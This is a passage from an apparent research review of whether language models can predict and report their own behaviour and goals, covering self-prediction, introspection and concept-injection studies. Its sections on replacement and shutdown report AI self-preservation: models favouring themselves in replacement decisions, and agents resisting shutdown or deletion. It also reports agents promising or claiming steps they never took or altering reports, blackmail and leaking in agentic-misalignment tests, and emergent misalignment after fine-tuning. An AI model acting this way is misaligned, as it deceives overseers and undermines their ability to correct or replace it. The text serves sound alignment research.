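Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, r is three quarters of c. The other models' average then accounts for 56% (0.75 squared) of the reliable variation in the model's behaviour, and the remaining 44% is specific to the model.

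This share was only about 0.04 for exam knowledge, because models largely find the same subjects hard. A model that knew only which subjects are hard for AI would predict its own results almost as well as one that knew itself perfectly, so finding no sign of self-knowledge there is almost no evidence that models lack it. The share was also low for reward hacking, at about 0.10.

At the other extreme, it was about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. The models differed so much in which requests led them to break policy that the other models' average did not help predict any one of them. Self-knowledge could therefore have improved the predictions a lot, but the correlation was +0.01 for self-reports from a description and +0.11 when the model saw the start of the task. This is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, but it comes from only seven conditions per model. The task is also a long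 conversation with a persistent customer, so a model might know its own tendencies but fail to foresee how the conversation would go.

Demographic bias is a better test because the model-specific share was 0.76, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, and the exact items contain everything it will see. Predictions from those items correlated at +0.26 with behaviour, whether the question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general. They added some information beyond the other models' average, with a partial correlation of +0.15 that was positive for nine of the twelve entries. If these models know something about their own behaviour, this is one of the most likely places to find it.

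The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, since behaviour can be stable and specific to a model even if the model has no way to report it. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

### Did the leading models do better?

On the four tests suited to comparing them, the leading models' self-reports had correlations only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' self-reports. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, models with better exam results tended to give better self-reports, but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

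Reasoning seemed to help some models think about the test items more than about themselves. With a little reasoning, the correlation between GPT-5.5's predictions from the exact items and its behaviour rose from +0.21 to +0.35. When it answered the same question about AI agents in general, the correlation with its own behaviour rose more, from +0.18 to +0.46. The leading models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted their own.

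These results have several limits. The tests are all public, and each correlation is based on 7 to 33 conditions. No model reasoned at more than low effort, although current assistants can reason for much longer. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. The questions asked for a single percentage, so a model could not report that it gives way only to users who sound like experts. When a model misreports what it would do, the study can't fully determine whether it lacks the knowledge or doesn't disclose it. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour brought only narrow gains.

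### Cautious, bold or wordy

A model that doesn't know in which subjects it gives way most might still roughly know its general traits, such as being more cautious than most assistants. Earlier studies looked for this general knowledge with personality questionnaires written for people. When a model's answers didn't match its behaviour, the reason could have been that human personality traits describe chatbots badly.

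In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) ruled this out by writing 300 questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and formed five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests. Three AI judges rated all of these responses for the same traits, and a panel of 151 people rated 300 of them.

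| Trait | Correlation of self-description with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | +0.18 | +0.59 |
| Deference (staying within the request) | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusal) | −0.14 | +0.63 |
| Boldness (originality and opinion) | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | +0.40 | +0.53 |
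| **Average** | **+0.09** | **+0.51** |

People and AI judges broadly agreed on what the models were like, but the models' self-descriptions bore little relation to those ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as one of the more guarded models.

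Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of +0.40, but with only 25 models that could be chance. Models that described themselves as wordy also didn't write noticeably longer responses. Contreras suggests that the self-descriptions reflect how much unrequested material a reader notices rather than length.

The human ratings were noisy, so even perfect self-descriptions would have reached correlations of only about 0.55 to 0.78. To place itself correctly among 25 assistants, a model also needs information about how cautious the others are, or must at least use the five-point scale as they do. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this by comparing each model with itself under different conditions. The two studies have different weaknesses but reach much the same result, so neither weakness is likely to explain all of it.

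A questionnaire can also be too general for a model's behaviour in one case to confirm or contradict its answer. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, addressed this by linking each self-rating to specific situations. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into statements about advice, such as a recommendation that anyone angry with another person should try to see that person's side. For each statement, they produced up to 16 scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. The 25 models they tested gave advice in their own words, and another model identified which action each had recommended.

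In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, while all ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait. When comparing advice with self-ratings, the researchers used only scenarios where fewer than 70% of people agreed. They excluded cases like this one because a model can truthfully say that it usually recommends one kind of action and still make an exception when the right choice is obvious.

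Even there, self-ratings often did not match advice. They frequently failed to predict which models would be more impulsive, assertive or empathetic than others. Every model also rated itself below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, while most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because the middle of a rating scale need not correspond to half of a particular set of scenarios. If the scenarios make acting quickly look attractive, a fairly careful adviser may recommend it often. Advice is also only one kind of behaviour, and a model that recommends a risk to a user might not take it when acting on its own.

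### What models say and do about being replaced

In agentic misalignment, one of the tests Blandfort and Pawar used, the model works for a company and reads the company's emails, where it may discover a plan that conflicts with its goal or a plan to replace it. It can respond by blackmailing someone, leaking documents or letting someone die. The test has 24 versions with different goals and threats, and each model went through every version 20 times.

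When asked how often they would do such things, models almost always answered 0%, even with the full instructions and emails in front of them. The models that did misbehave underestimated how often they would do so by 33 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the small GPT-5.4 nano never took a harmful action in any version, so 0% was correct for them, unless they behaved well only because they recognised a test. A user could not have told from an answer of 0% alone whether it was accurate.

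Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for self-preservation without asking them about it, because training can teach a model to deny the motive without changing its decisions. They gave a model the benchmark scores of an AI system in use and of a proposed replacement that was up to five percentage points better, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. Its recommendation should have been the same in both roles, because the scores were the same.

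The researchers counted how often a model favored itself in both roles, keeping the old system when it was the old system and choosing the new one when it was the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without reasoning. A model that chose at random would do this 25% of the time, but it would vote against itself in both roles just as often, which the models almost never did.

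The reasons models gave changed along with their decisions. As the old system, they cited costs and risks of switching that the scenario hadn't mentioned. As the replacement, they dismissed those costs and called the same small improvement a critical advantage. The reversals were most common when the improvement was small enough to argue about. Telling one model, Qwen3 30B without reasoning, to accept replacement reduced its rate from 77% to 32%.

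These results could partly come from role-play, since a model told that it is the proposed replacement may argue for itself as a salesperson would. A low rate is also hard to interpret. When the researchers repeated the test with real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so its low rate may reflect deference more than careful weighing of the evidence.

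*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared words and actions more directly. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as shutting down, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own error. The agent has tools for carrying out the decision, and a log records which ones it uses. AI judges rated whether the agent had tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed, and a check of the log using fixed rules showed whether that outcome happened.

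Fifteen models went through 6,944 of these episodes and showed self-preservation in 26%. In 70% of those cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed. The researchers compared the models' statements in these cases with their actions.

| What happened | Share of self-preservation cases |
|---|---|
| Words and actions matched | 43% |
| The agent promised to take the step but never did | 35% |
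| The agent claimed to have taken the step but hadn't | 9% |
| The agent took the step but altered its content, for example by leaving facts out of a report | 13% |

An agent that resists being stopped can still accurately report what it will do. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite learned that stopping for a security update would mean permanent deletion. It said it would keep running, and it did.

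These figures cover only the episodes in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents break promises overall. The promises also differ from the forecasts in the study by Blandfort and Pawar, because the agents made them while carrying out the task. Some promises may have been broken through incompetence, as when an agent ended the conversation too early. Still, it should be easier for an agent to say what it is about to do than to predict its behaviour across a whole class of situations, and the agents often got even the easier task wrong.

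The behaviour also varied too much between models for a general statement about AI assistants to fit them all. Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preservation in 4% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64%, although Google makes both. An accurate self-report would also need to mention the circumstances. In 12 systematically varied scenarios, agents resisted and blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced permanent deletion and in 12% when they faced only restrictions. Replacing deletion with restrictions cut Claude Haiku 5.5's rate by 39 percentage points but hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

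The reasons agents gave for resisting were more informative than their promises. Some agents mentioned their own fate, and others mentioned the task they would leave unfinished. When the researchers replaced deletion with restrictions, the share of episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the researchers made the work less likely to fail without the agent, the share citing the task fell by about half and the share citing the agent's own fate didn't change. Across many episodes, the reasons agents gave changed with the conditions that affected their behaviour, though Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof of what motivated any particular agent.

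## The case that self-assessment should carry over to goals

The optimistic view starts from the finding that a model can often judge whether it knows something. According to this argument, the model must draw on its own internal state to do so, because the question alone doesn't settle what that particular model knows. If that state also includes the model's tendencies, the model could use it to predict what it would choose, just as it does to judge whether it would answer correctly. These models' poor predictions of their own behaviour might then only mean that developers haven't yet trained them to use their internal state this way.

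### The hope that honesty generalises

Kadavath and colleagues expressed the hope behind this argument, though they did not argue for all of it. They treat honesty as several overlapping abilities, including self-knowledge. Their definition of self-knowledge covers both kinds of question, since it includes models knowing what they know and making "accurate predictions about their own behavior and reasoning". However, their experiments tested only whether models know what they know.

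"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also proposed using self-knowledge to study generalisation, which is how well something learned on one kind of case carries over to others. Developers can check a model's honesty about trivia, but not about matters where the model knows more than they do. If honesty learned on trivia carried over to those matters, developers could train it on questions they can check and rely on it elsewhere. One obvious use would be a model's reports about its own goals, which are among the hardest things to check. However, P(IK) had shown only partial transfer, and only between questions about knowledge.

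The researchers gave several warnings that matter more for goals than for trivia. They expected some of their methods to work less well after post-training. They also noted that pre-training teaches a model to imitate human writing, so it can't supply facts that no human knew. Those include what goals a new model will turn out to have. Finally, a model might learn to deceive people to earn their approval, and its self-assessments could then become less honest even as its abilities grew.

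### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggested one way a model could answer questions about itself, which they called self-simulation. When asked how it would respond to a prompt, the model internally computes its response, works out the property the question is about, and reports only that property. The same procedure could answer questions about both knowledge and goals, as these invented examples show.

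| Step | "Would I get this right?" | "Would I take the long-term option?" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the imagined prompt | What is the capital of Australia? | Should I spend my bonus or put it in my pension? |
| Compute the likely response | "Canberra", far ahead of "Sydney" | "Put it in your pension" |
| Read off the property | One answer clearly stands out | The response favours the later benefit |
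| Report it | "Yes, probably" | "Yes" |

All of this has to happen before the model writes the first word of its answer. A network computes in layers, each working on the results of the one before. Earlier layers would need to arrive at something like "Canberra", and later layers would need to assess it.

If models work this way, a question about a model's choice may even be easier for it than a question about whether its answer is correct. Whether a response favours the long-term option depends only on the response, but its correctness also depends on the world, so the model has to judge correctness from a clue, such as how far one answer stands out from the rest.

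A model that predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself uses the same weights that would produce the behaviour, so it doesn't need a stored description of itself. If further training changes the behaviour, the predictions should change too.

### Predicting short responses

Binder and colleagues tested this idea by asking models about their own responses to short prompts. One prompt is a question about whether to charge customers for software updates, with two possible answers, and the model has to say whether it would pick the wealth-seeking one. Other questions are about the second character of the response or its ethical stance.

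The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 30,000 such questions with the true answers. Its accuracy on prompt sets it had not trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Many of the properties have many possible values, so a score below 50% can still be well above chance.

Another model could also learn a lot from that many examples, so the main test compared self-prediction with predictions by a second model trained on the same facts. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. Models trained to predict themselves were also better calibrated than models trained to predict others.

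In a further test, the researchers changed how GPT-4o responded to the prompts, without training it on new answers to questions about those responses. They then checked whether its predictions matched the new behaviour or the old on prompts where its response had changed.

| Property of the response | Predictions matching new behaviour | Predictions matching old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% |
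| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Ethical stance | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of all properties | 35.4% | 21.7% |

The result for ethical stance looks most relevant to goals, but it has a simpler explanation than self-simulation. Training a model to express a certain view may make it express that view in answer to any question, including one about itself. This explanation works less well for the second character, because the model has to give a single letter that it was never trained to say more often. That effect is smaller but is better evidence of self-simulation.

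The training did not help models predict properties of long responses or perform related tasks that differed more from the training examples. Self-simulation would explain the trouble with long responses. A model can compute a one-word response in one forward pass, but the tone of a long review depends on hundreds of passes, each building on the words before. Much of the behaviour that would reveal a goal also takes many passes, such as an agent's work on a task over several hours.

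Under the stricter definition that Song and colleagues proposed, self-simulation might not count as introspection, because anyone with access to the model can give it the prompt and read the response. Doing so takes about as much effort as asking for a prediction and is more reliable. Someone who wants to know a model's goals could still use predictions from self-simulation. Predictions would be most useful for situations that are dangerous or expensive to set up, and one from self-simulation would be as useful there as one from any other source.

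### Describing a behaviour that training never named

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that their training examples demonstrated but did not state. Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky decisions or insecure code. When asked, the models could describe these tendencies, although nobody had trained them to do so. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) builds on this study.

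Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour stay accurate when that behaviour changes twice. They used emergent misalignment, an effect in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in much broader ways. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning each model on correct answers or secure code.

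At each stage, the researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They also asked the models to rate themselves in several ways. One test had the models answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful". Another asked what the models would prefer in imagined situations, such as avoiding harm or accepting it if it served their goals. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to 0 on all of them.

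| Models | Harmfulness of responses | Self-rated harmfulness | Harmful preferences stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. These self-ratings look far more accurate than the self-reports in the previous section, but the task was easier. The models only had to detect a large change in their general character, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model would misbehave more.

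Some of the agreement may also have come from the training. A model that has learned to give wrong answers may call itself harmful because "harmless" would have counted as the correct answer before the training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, and they had not learned to answer questions wrongly. Training may instead have made the models play a villain, which would include describing themselves as one. The self-description would then be part of the harmful behaviour instead of a report on it. It could still serve as a warning, as long as it changed along with the rest of the behaviour.

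In the smaller models, self-ratings did not match harmfulness after the corrective trivia training. The training cut the full-sized GPT-4.1's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18, but the reported averages imply that the two smaller models improved only from about 0.67 to 0.56. Self-ratings averaged 0.14 across all three sizes, so those of the smaller two can't have averaged more than about 0.21. The smaller models described themselves as safe while remaining nearly as harmful as before, so a developer who relied on self-ratings to check the repair would have been misled.

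An experiment with less obvious traits gives the optimistic view better support. Plunkett and others (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models then reported these weights accurately, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). The models could not have read the weights anywhere or guessed them from what AI systems are usually like, and the weights did not suggest a villain character. But Plunkett and others noted that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of examining how they were deciding.

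### Injecting a concept

In all these experiments, researchers compare a model's statements about itself with its behavior. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a model more directly by altering its internal state in a known way and asking the model whether it detected the change. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens this approach to neurosurgery.

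The method, called concept injection, uses a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* records the activations a for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts their average for other words:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

In the test, a prompt tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, the experimenter adds the pattern to its activations in one layer:

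new a = a + s × v

where s is the strength of the injection. If s is too small, the model notices nothing. If it is too large, the model may lose the thread completely. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, one answer was that fruits and vegetables "are good for me".

A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, identified the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. To check whether the injection simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. The model did not say yes any more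 often.

The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave 2 answers out of 50 that suggested it had noticed the concept. Base models did no better than chance even with the explanation, which suggests that post-training is needed to bring out the ability.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of goals because it concerns what a model meant to do. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations before the word, Claude accepted it as intentional. Claude seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state as well as against the conversation. However, an intention to say one word is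 much narrower than a goal that shapes behaviour across situations.

*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) suggests that a model may detect more than it reports. When asked about a concept injected earlier in the conversation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied the injection. Yet its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection could work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, although its answers still carried only 1.05 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept every time. On the optimistic view, this result suggests that a model's poor self-reports may understate what it could tell us if asked in the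 right way.

### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues object that a model can pass the injection test without knowing anything about its internal state as such. Every trial is either normal or tampered with, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are either both true or both false. They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

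The researchers could not experiment on Claude's activations, so they used models with public weights. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B performed like Claude. They correctly detected a fair number of injected thoughts and raised few false alarms on normal trials. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Adding a third option, for a manipulated prompt, did not solve the problem. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

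The researchers conclude only that success in the original test isn't evidence of introspection. They accept that training could probably teach a model to tell the two manipulations apart, but they would still want to know how it did so. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers got too large would also detect injections, without monitoring anything in the sense they require. Similarly, they argue that the model in Binder and colleagues' result uses something an outsider lacks when it simulates its own response, but need not represent any fact about its own state.

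For learning about goals, whether a model can say what a state is about matters more than whether it can tell where the state came from. A person can know that they are thinking about bread without knowing why. Lindsey required the model to name the concept, so the confusion between injections and prompts doesn't explain the whole result. But an injected pattern for "bread" also makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that notices something odd and says yes might then name the right concept without having examined anything. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can detect that something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept.

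Attempts to replicate the original result in other models have had mixed success. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failure with a much larger Llama model than the one that seemed to succeed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Singh and colleagues checked only whether the model reported an injection, while the post used a stricter criterion. The post suggests that Anthropic's post-training, including the character it gives Claude, may account for the difference between Claude and Llama.

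*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), the broadest review so far, repeats a year of injection experiments on many models and describes the results as "fairly messy". Assistants often deny having mental states because of how they see themselves as AI, which can hide the fact that they detected an injection. Shiller also tested explanations that don't involve introspection and found that they could account for much of what looked like introspection. Outsiders can't run the same checks on the most promising models, including Claude, so Shiller thinks it is up to the companies with access to show that their models are different.

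### What the view predicts

The main rival view is that a model's picture of itself comes from what people have written about AI and from the statements that earned good ratings in training. *LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports evidence for this view. Leading models know which family they belong to, but not which version they are unless their instructions tell them. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of AI capability. Models barely changed their estimates even when they could use the web and write code to test themselves, except when they worked out how recent their training data was and concluded that they must be a newer model.

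Self-simulation is still possible despite these results, because a response to an imagined prompt wouldn't contain a version number or an index score. The two views make different predictions about behaviour, especially when a model behaves unlike other AI systems. If models consult their own state, each should predict its own behaviour better than that of other models. Binder and colleagues found this for short responses after fine-tuning, but Blandfort and Pawar found almost no sign of it for misbehaviour.

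Seeing the exact situation should also help a model more when it is asked about itself than when it is asked about AI agents in general, because only the question about itself calls for self-simulation. Blandfort and Pawar found this pattern, though the general question still gave slightly better predictions.

The boldest prediction is that practice on checkable questions about itself will improve a model's answers about its goals. Suppose researchers train a model to predict its exam answers and the wording of its responses, then train it to have an unusual preference, using examples that never name that preference. If the optimistic view is right, the model should describe the preference more accurately than a copy with the same preference but no practice in self-prediction. If the model's self-image comes from outside the model, the practice should make no difference.

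## The case that questions about goals are a different problem

The questions "Do I know this?" and "What would I do?" differ in ways that could explain why models answer the first better, although in the optimistic argument they are two uses of one ability. A model can work out whether it knows something by thinking about the subject, and its training rewards getting the subject right. One run of the network may also be enough to produce the answer. None of this is true of questions about what the model would do. Human writing about AI also contains a ready-made answer to those questions, which may not fit the model being asked.

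### Looking at the world instead of oneself

If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and alliances, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. The philosopher Gareth Evans used this example to explain how people know their own beliefs. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) quotes his remark that when we say what we believe, our eyes are "so to speak, or occasionally literally, directed outward".

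A model can treat many questions about its own knowledge as questions about the subject matter. If asked whether it knows who wrote *Middlemarch*, it can think about the novel and try to name the author. It still has to judge whether its answer is correct, but that is also mostly a question about books.

"Would you abandon a correct answer if the user objected?" is harder to replace with a question about the world. The closest one is whether one should abandon a correct answer, and a model can answer that correctly without learning anything about what it would do.

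The best reply comes from the philosopher Alex Byrne, who tries to extend Evans's idea to desire. In *Knowing What I Want*, he first states a rule for belief: "If p, believe that you believe that p." You can apply this rule to yourself only if you already take p to be true, so the conclusion is bound to be right, even when p is false. Someone who sees a wet umbrella and wrongly concludes that it is still raining does believe that it is raining. The rule would often fail if you applied it to a colleague, because the fact that it is raining is no evidence about what anyone believes.

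For desire, Byrne begins with a choice between restaurants. When someone asks which one you want to go to, you think about the food, the décor and the journey. This suggests the rule "if something is the best option, believe that you want to do it". But you may also want to go to the second-best restaurant, and you may not want to go to the best one if the evening will be dull wherever you eat. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", meaning pleasant or excellent, because the rule would be circular if "desirable" meant "desired".

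Unlike the rule for belief, this one can fail. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride would be lovely but not wanting to go. He says such cases are unusual, because people mostly want what they judge desirable. The person on the sofa can also avoid wrongly concluding that they want to cycle, because they know that they intend to stay there and that staying has little to recommend it.

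Philosophers disagree about whether such an extension is possible. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) ranks outward-looking accounts among the more promising explanations of self-knowledge, and *Introspection, transparency, and desire* builds on Byrne's work to defend such an account of how we know our desires. But Byrne quotes Nichols and Stich, who see no plausible way to turn questions about desires into questions about the world.

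Byrne's rule works for a language model only if the model tends to do what it judges desirable, and developers want to find out whether it does. Post-training teaches assistants a great deal about which actions people approve of, so a model that followed the rule would report good behaviour whether or not it behaved well. It also couldn't correct itself as the person on the sofa does, because it isn't in the situation it is being asked about.

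Some results fit this worry. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models had only a description to go on, asking them about themselves instead of AI agents in general lowered the rates of harmful behaviour they predicted by 15 percentage points. It raised the exam scores they predicted. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than their planned ones. They also told models which two values conflicted in a situation and asked for an answer on a graded scale. These answers correlated with behaviour at only +0.09. This tests Byrne's idea only roughly, since considering two named values is not the same as weighing up a real choice.

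Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, raises the further problem that looking outward may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. This does little harm for questions about knowledge, because a model that works out an answer on the spot can still give that answer. But if thinking about a choice gives a model a preference it didn't have before, its report is weak evidence of what it was aiming at earlier or will aim at in another conversation.

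If thinking about the subject helps models judge their knowledge, seeing the test questions should help them most when they predict their exam results. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, seeing the questions raised the correlation for exam results from +0.06 to +0.43, the highest in any of the nine tests. But it helped almost as much with sycophancy, raising the correlation from +0.03 to +0.37. A model may notice that it is unsure of an answer and infer that it would give in. Thinking about the subject can therefore help with some questions about behaviour too, so the contrast between these and questions about knowledge is less sharp than Evans's example suggests.

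### What training rewards

Pre-training penalises wrong probabilities in much the same way as the training for P(IK) did. If 80% of documents continue a certain sentence with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney", the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80%. A model therefore does best when it is exactly as unsure as the text warrants. Pre-training teaches the model what people write, which only roughly matches what is true, but later training on tasks with checkable answers rewards it for being correct.

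Ordinary training contains no similar penalty for wrong forecasts of the model's own behaviour. If a model says it would never give way to a user and then gives way in another conversation, nothing in training connects the two events. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is one reason self-reports are poor. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a related argument by Robert Long that models learn to reproduce text, not to make accurate statements about themselves. But Long also argued that their ability to represent their own uncertainty is already a rudimentary form of introspection.

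Feedback seems to matter for people too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) expected university admissions officers to describe fairly accurately how they weigh applications, because they learn explicit rules and get feedback on whether they are following them. An insomniac who blames stress gets no such correction, because even after sleeping well during the most stressful week of their life, they can conclude that the stress wore them out.

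But a lack of reward can't be the full explanation. As the previous section described, models trained to take risks could describe that tendency without being trained to describe it, and other models reported the arbitrary weights they had learned to give the features of a decision. Rewarding correct answers also doesn't directly teach a model to admit its limits, since it can encourage guessing. Training may give a model much of the information it needs to judge an answer without rewarding it for reporting its doubts.

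### One response and many

When a model processes a prompt, it computes probabilities for its response to that prompt. A disposition is a rate averaged over many situations, so it depends on the model's policy, which is how it responds across all of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single forward pass contains such a rate, which "exists only procedurally" in the weights. On this view, fine-tuning can teach a model to read off a property of a response it is already computing, but it can teach a rate only as a memorised fact, which goes out of date if the behaviour changes.

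This interpretation doesn't divide questions about knowledge from questions about behaviour, because a researcher can ask either kind about one prompt or about many.

| | One prompt | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Models separate questions they can answer from those they can't fairly well | Predicted exam scores by subject correlate with real scores at +0.06 |
| **Behaviour** | After fine-tuning, models predict some properties of their short responses | Predicted rates of giving way by subject correlate with real rates at +0.03 |

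The two figures on the right come from Blandfort and Pawar's study, and both tests used the same exam questions. From a description alone, models were about as bad at predicting which subjects they knew as at predicting where they would give way. Exam results did follow a stable pattern, since the average of other models' scores predicted them at +0.83. So some of the apparent gap between models' self-knowledge about facts and about behaviour may come from how researchers ask. They usually ask about facts one question at a time and about behaviour in bulk. That doesn't make questions about goals easier, because goals by definition concern many situations.

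It would be strong evidence against this interpretation if researchers found a pattern in a single forward pass that encoded how often a model behaves a certain way across situations. To be convincing, the pattern would have to change when further training changed the behaviour, and altering the pattern would have to alter the model's self-report. Some broad tendencies might be encoded this way. For example, a model trained to take risks could carry a general "take the risk" signal in every pass and base its self-report on that signal, without simulating any particular gamble. Models' accurate reports of their trained tendencies are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but those experiments compared the reports with behaviour and did not look for the signal.

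Accurate self-reports after long reasoning would instead show that a model can get around the limit of a single pass. It could write out twenty imagined conversations, decide what it would do in each and count the results. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a little reasoning left self-reports from a description largely unchanged, although more might help. The imagined conversations would also have to resemble the real ones. As described earlier, models' behaviour in newly written scenarios predicted the original measurements poorly, and no better when the writer of the scenarios had seen the original test items (a correlation of +0.11).

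### A ready-made answer

A model that has no information about its own tendencies can still describe them fluently, because its training data contains a lot of writing about how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar think most self-descriptions come from that writing, because models' answers described other models nearly as well as the models that gave them. Psychologists had used much the same comparison on people.

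Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on common ideas about what causes what. In their main test, Nisbett and a colleague named Bellows asked women to read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant in four ways and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured the actual influence by comparing ratings from groups who had read different versions. Separate observers heard only a summary of the details and said how each would influence their own judgment.

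| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and true influence | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | +0.94 | +0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | +0.14 | +0.84 |
| Flexibility | +0.11 | +0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | +0.89 |

*Figures are correlations.*

Participants were nearly always wrong about three of the ratings and right about intelligence, but the observers closely agreed with them on all four. Both groups probably relied on the same ideas. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, but few suspect that expecting to meet someone makes that person seem more likeable.

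This comparison is more informative than the better-known stories of confabulation, in which people confidently give false reasons for their choices, because those stories can't show how people are sometimes right about themselves. Participants' reports about intelligence were very accurate, but the observers' guesses were slightly more so, at +0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. A language model's correct statement about itself needs to pass the same test.

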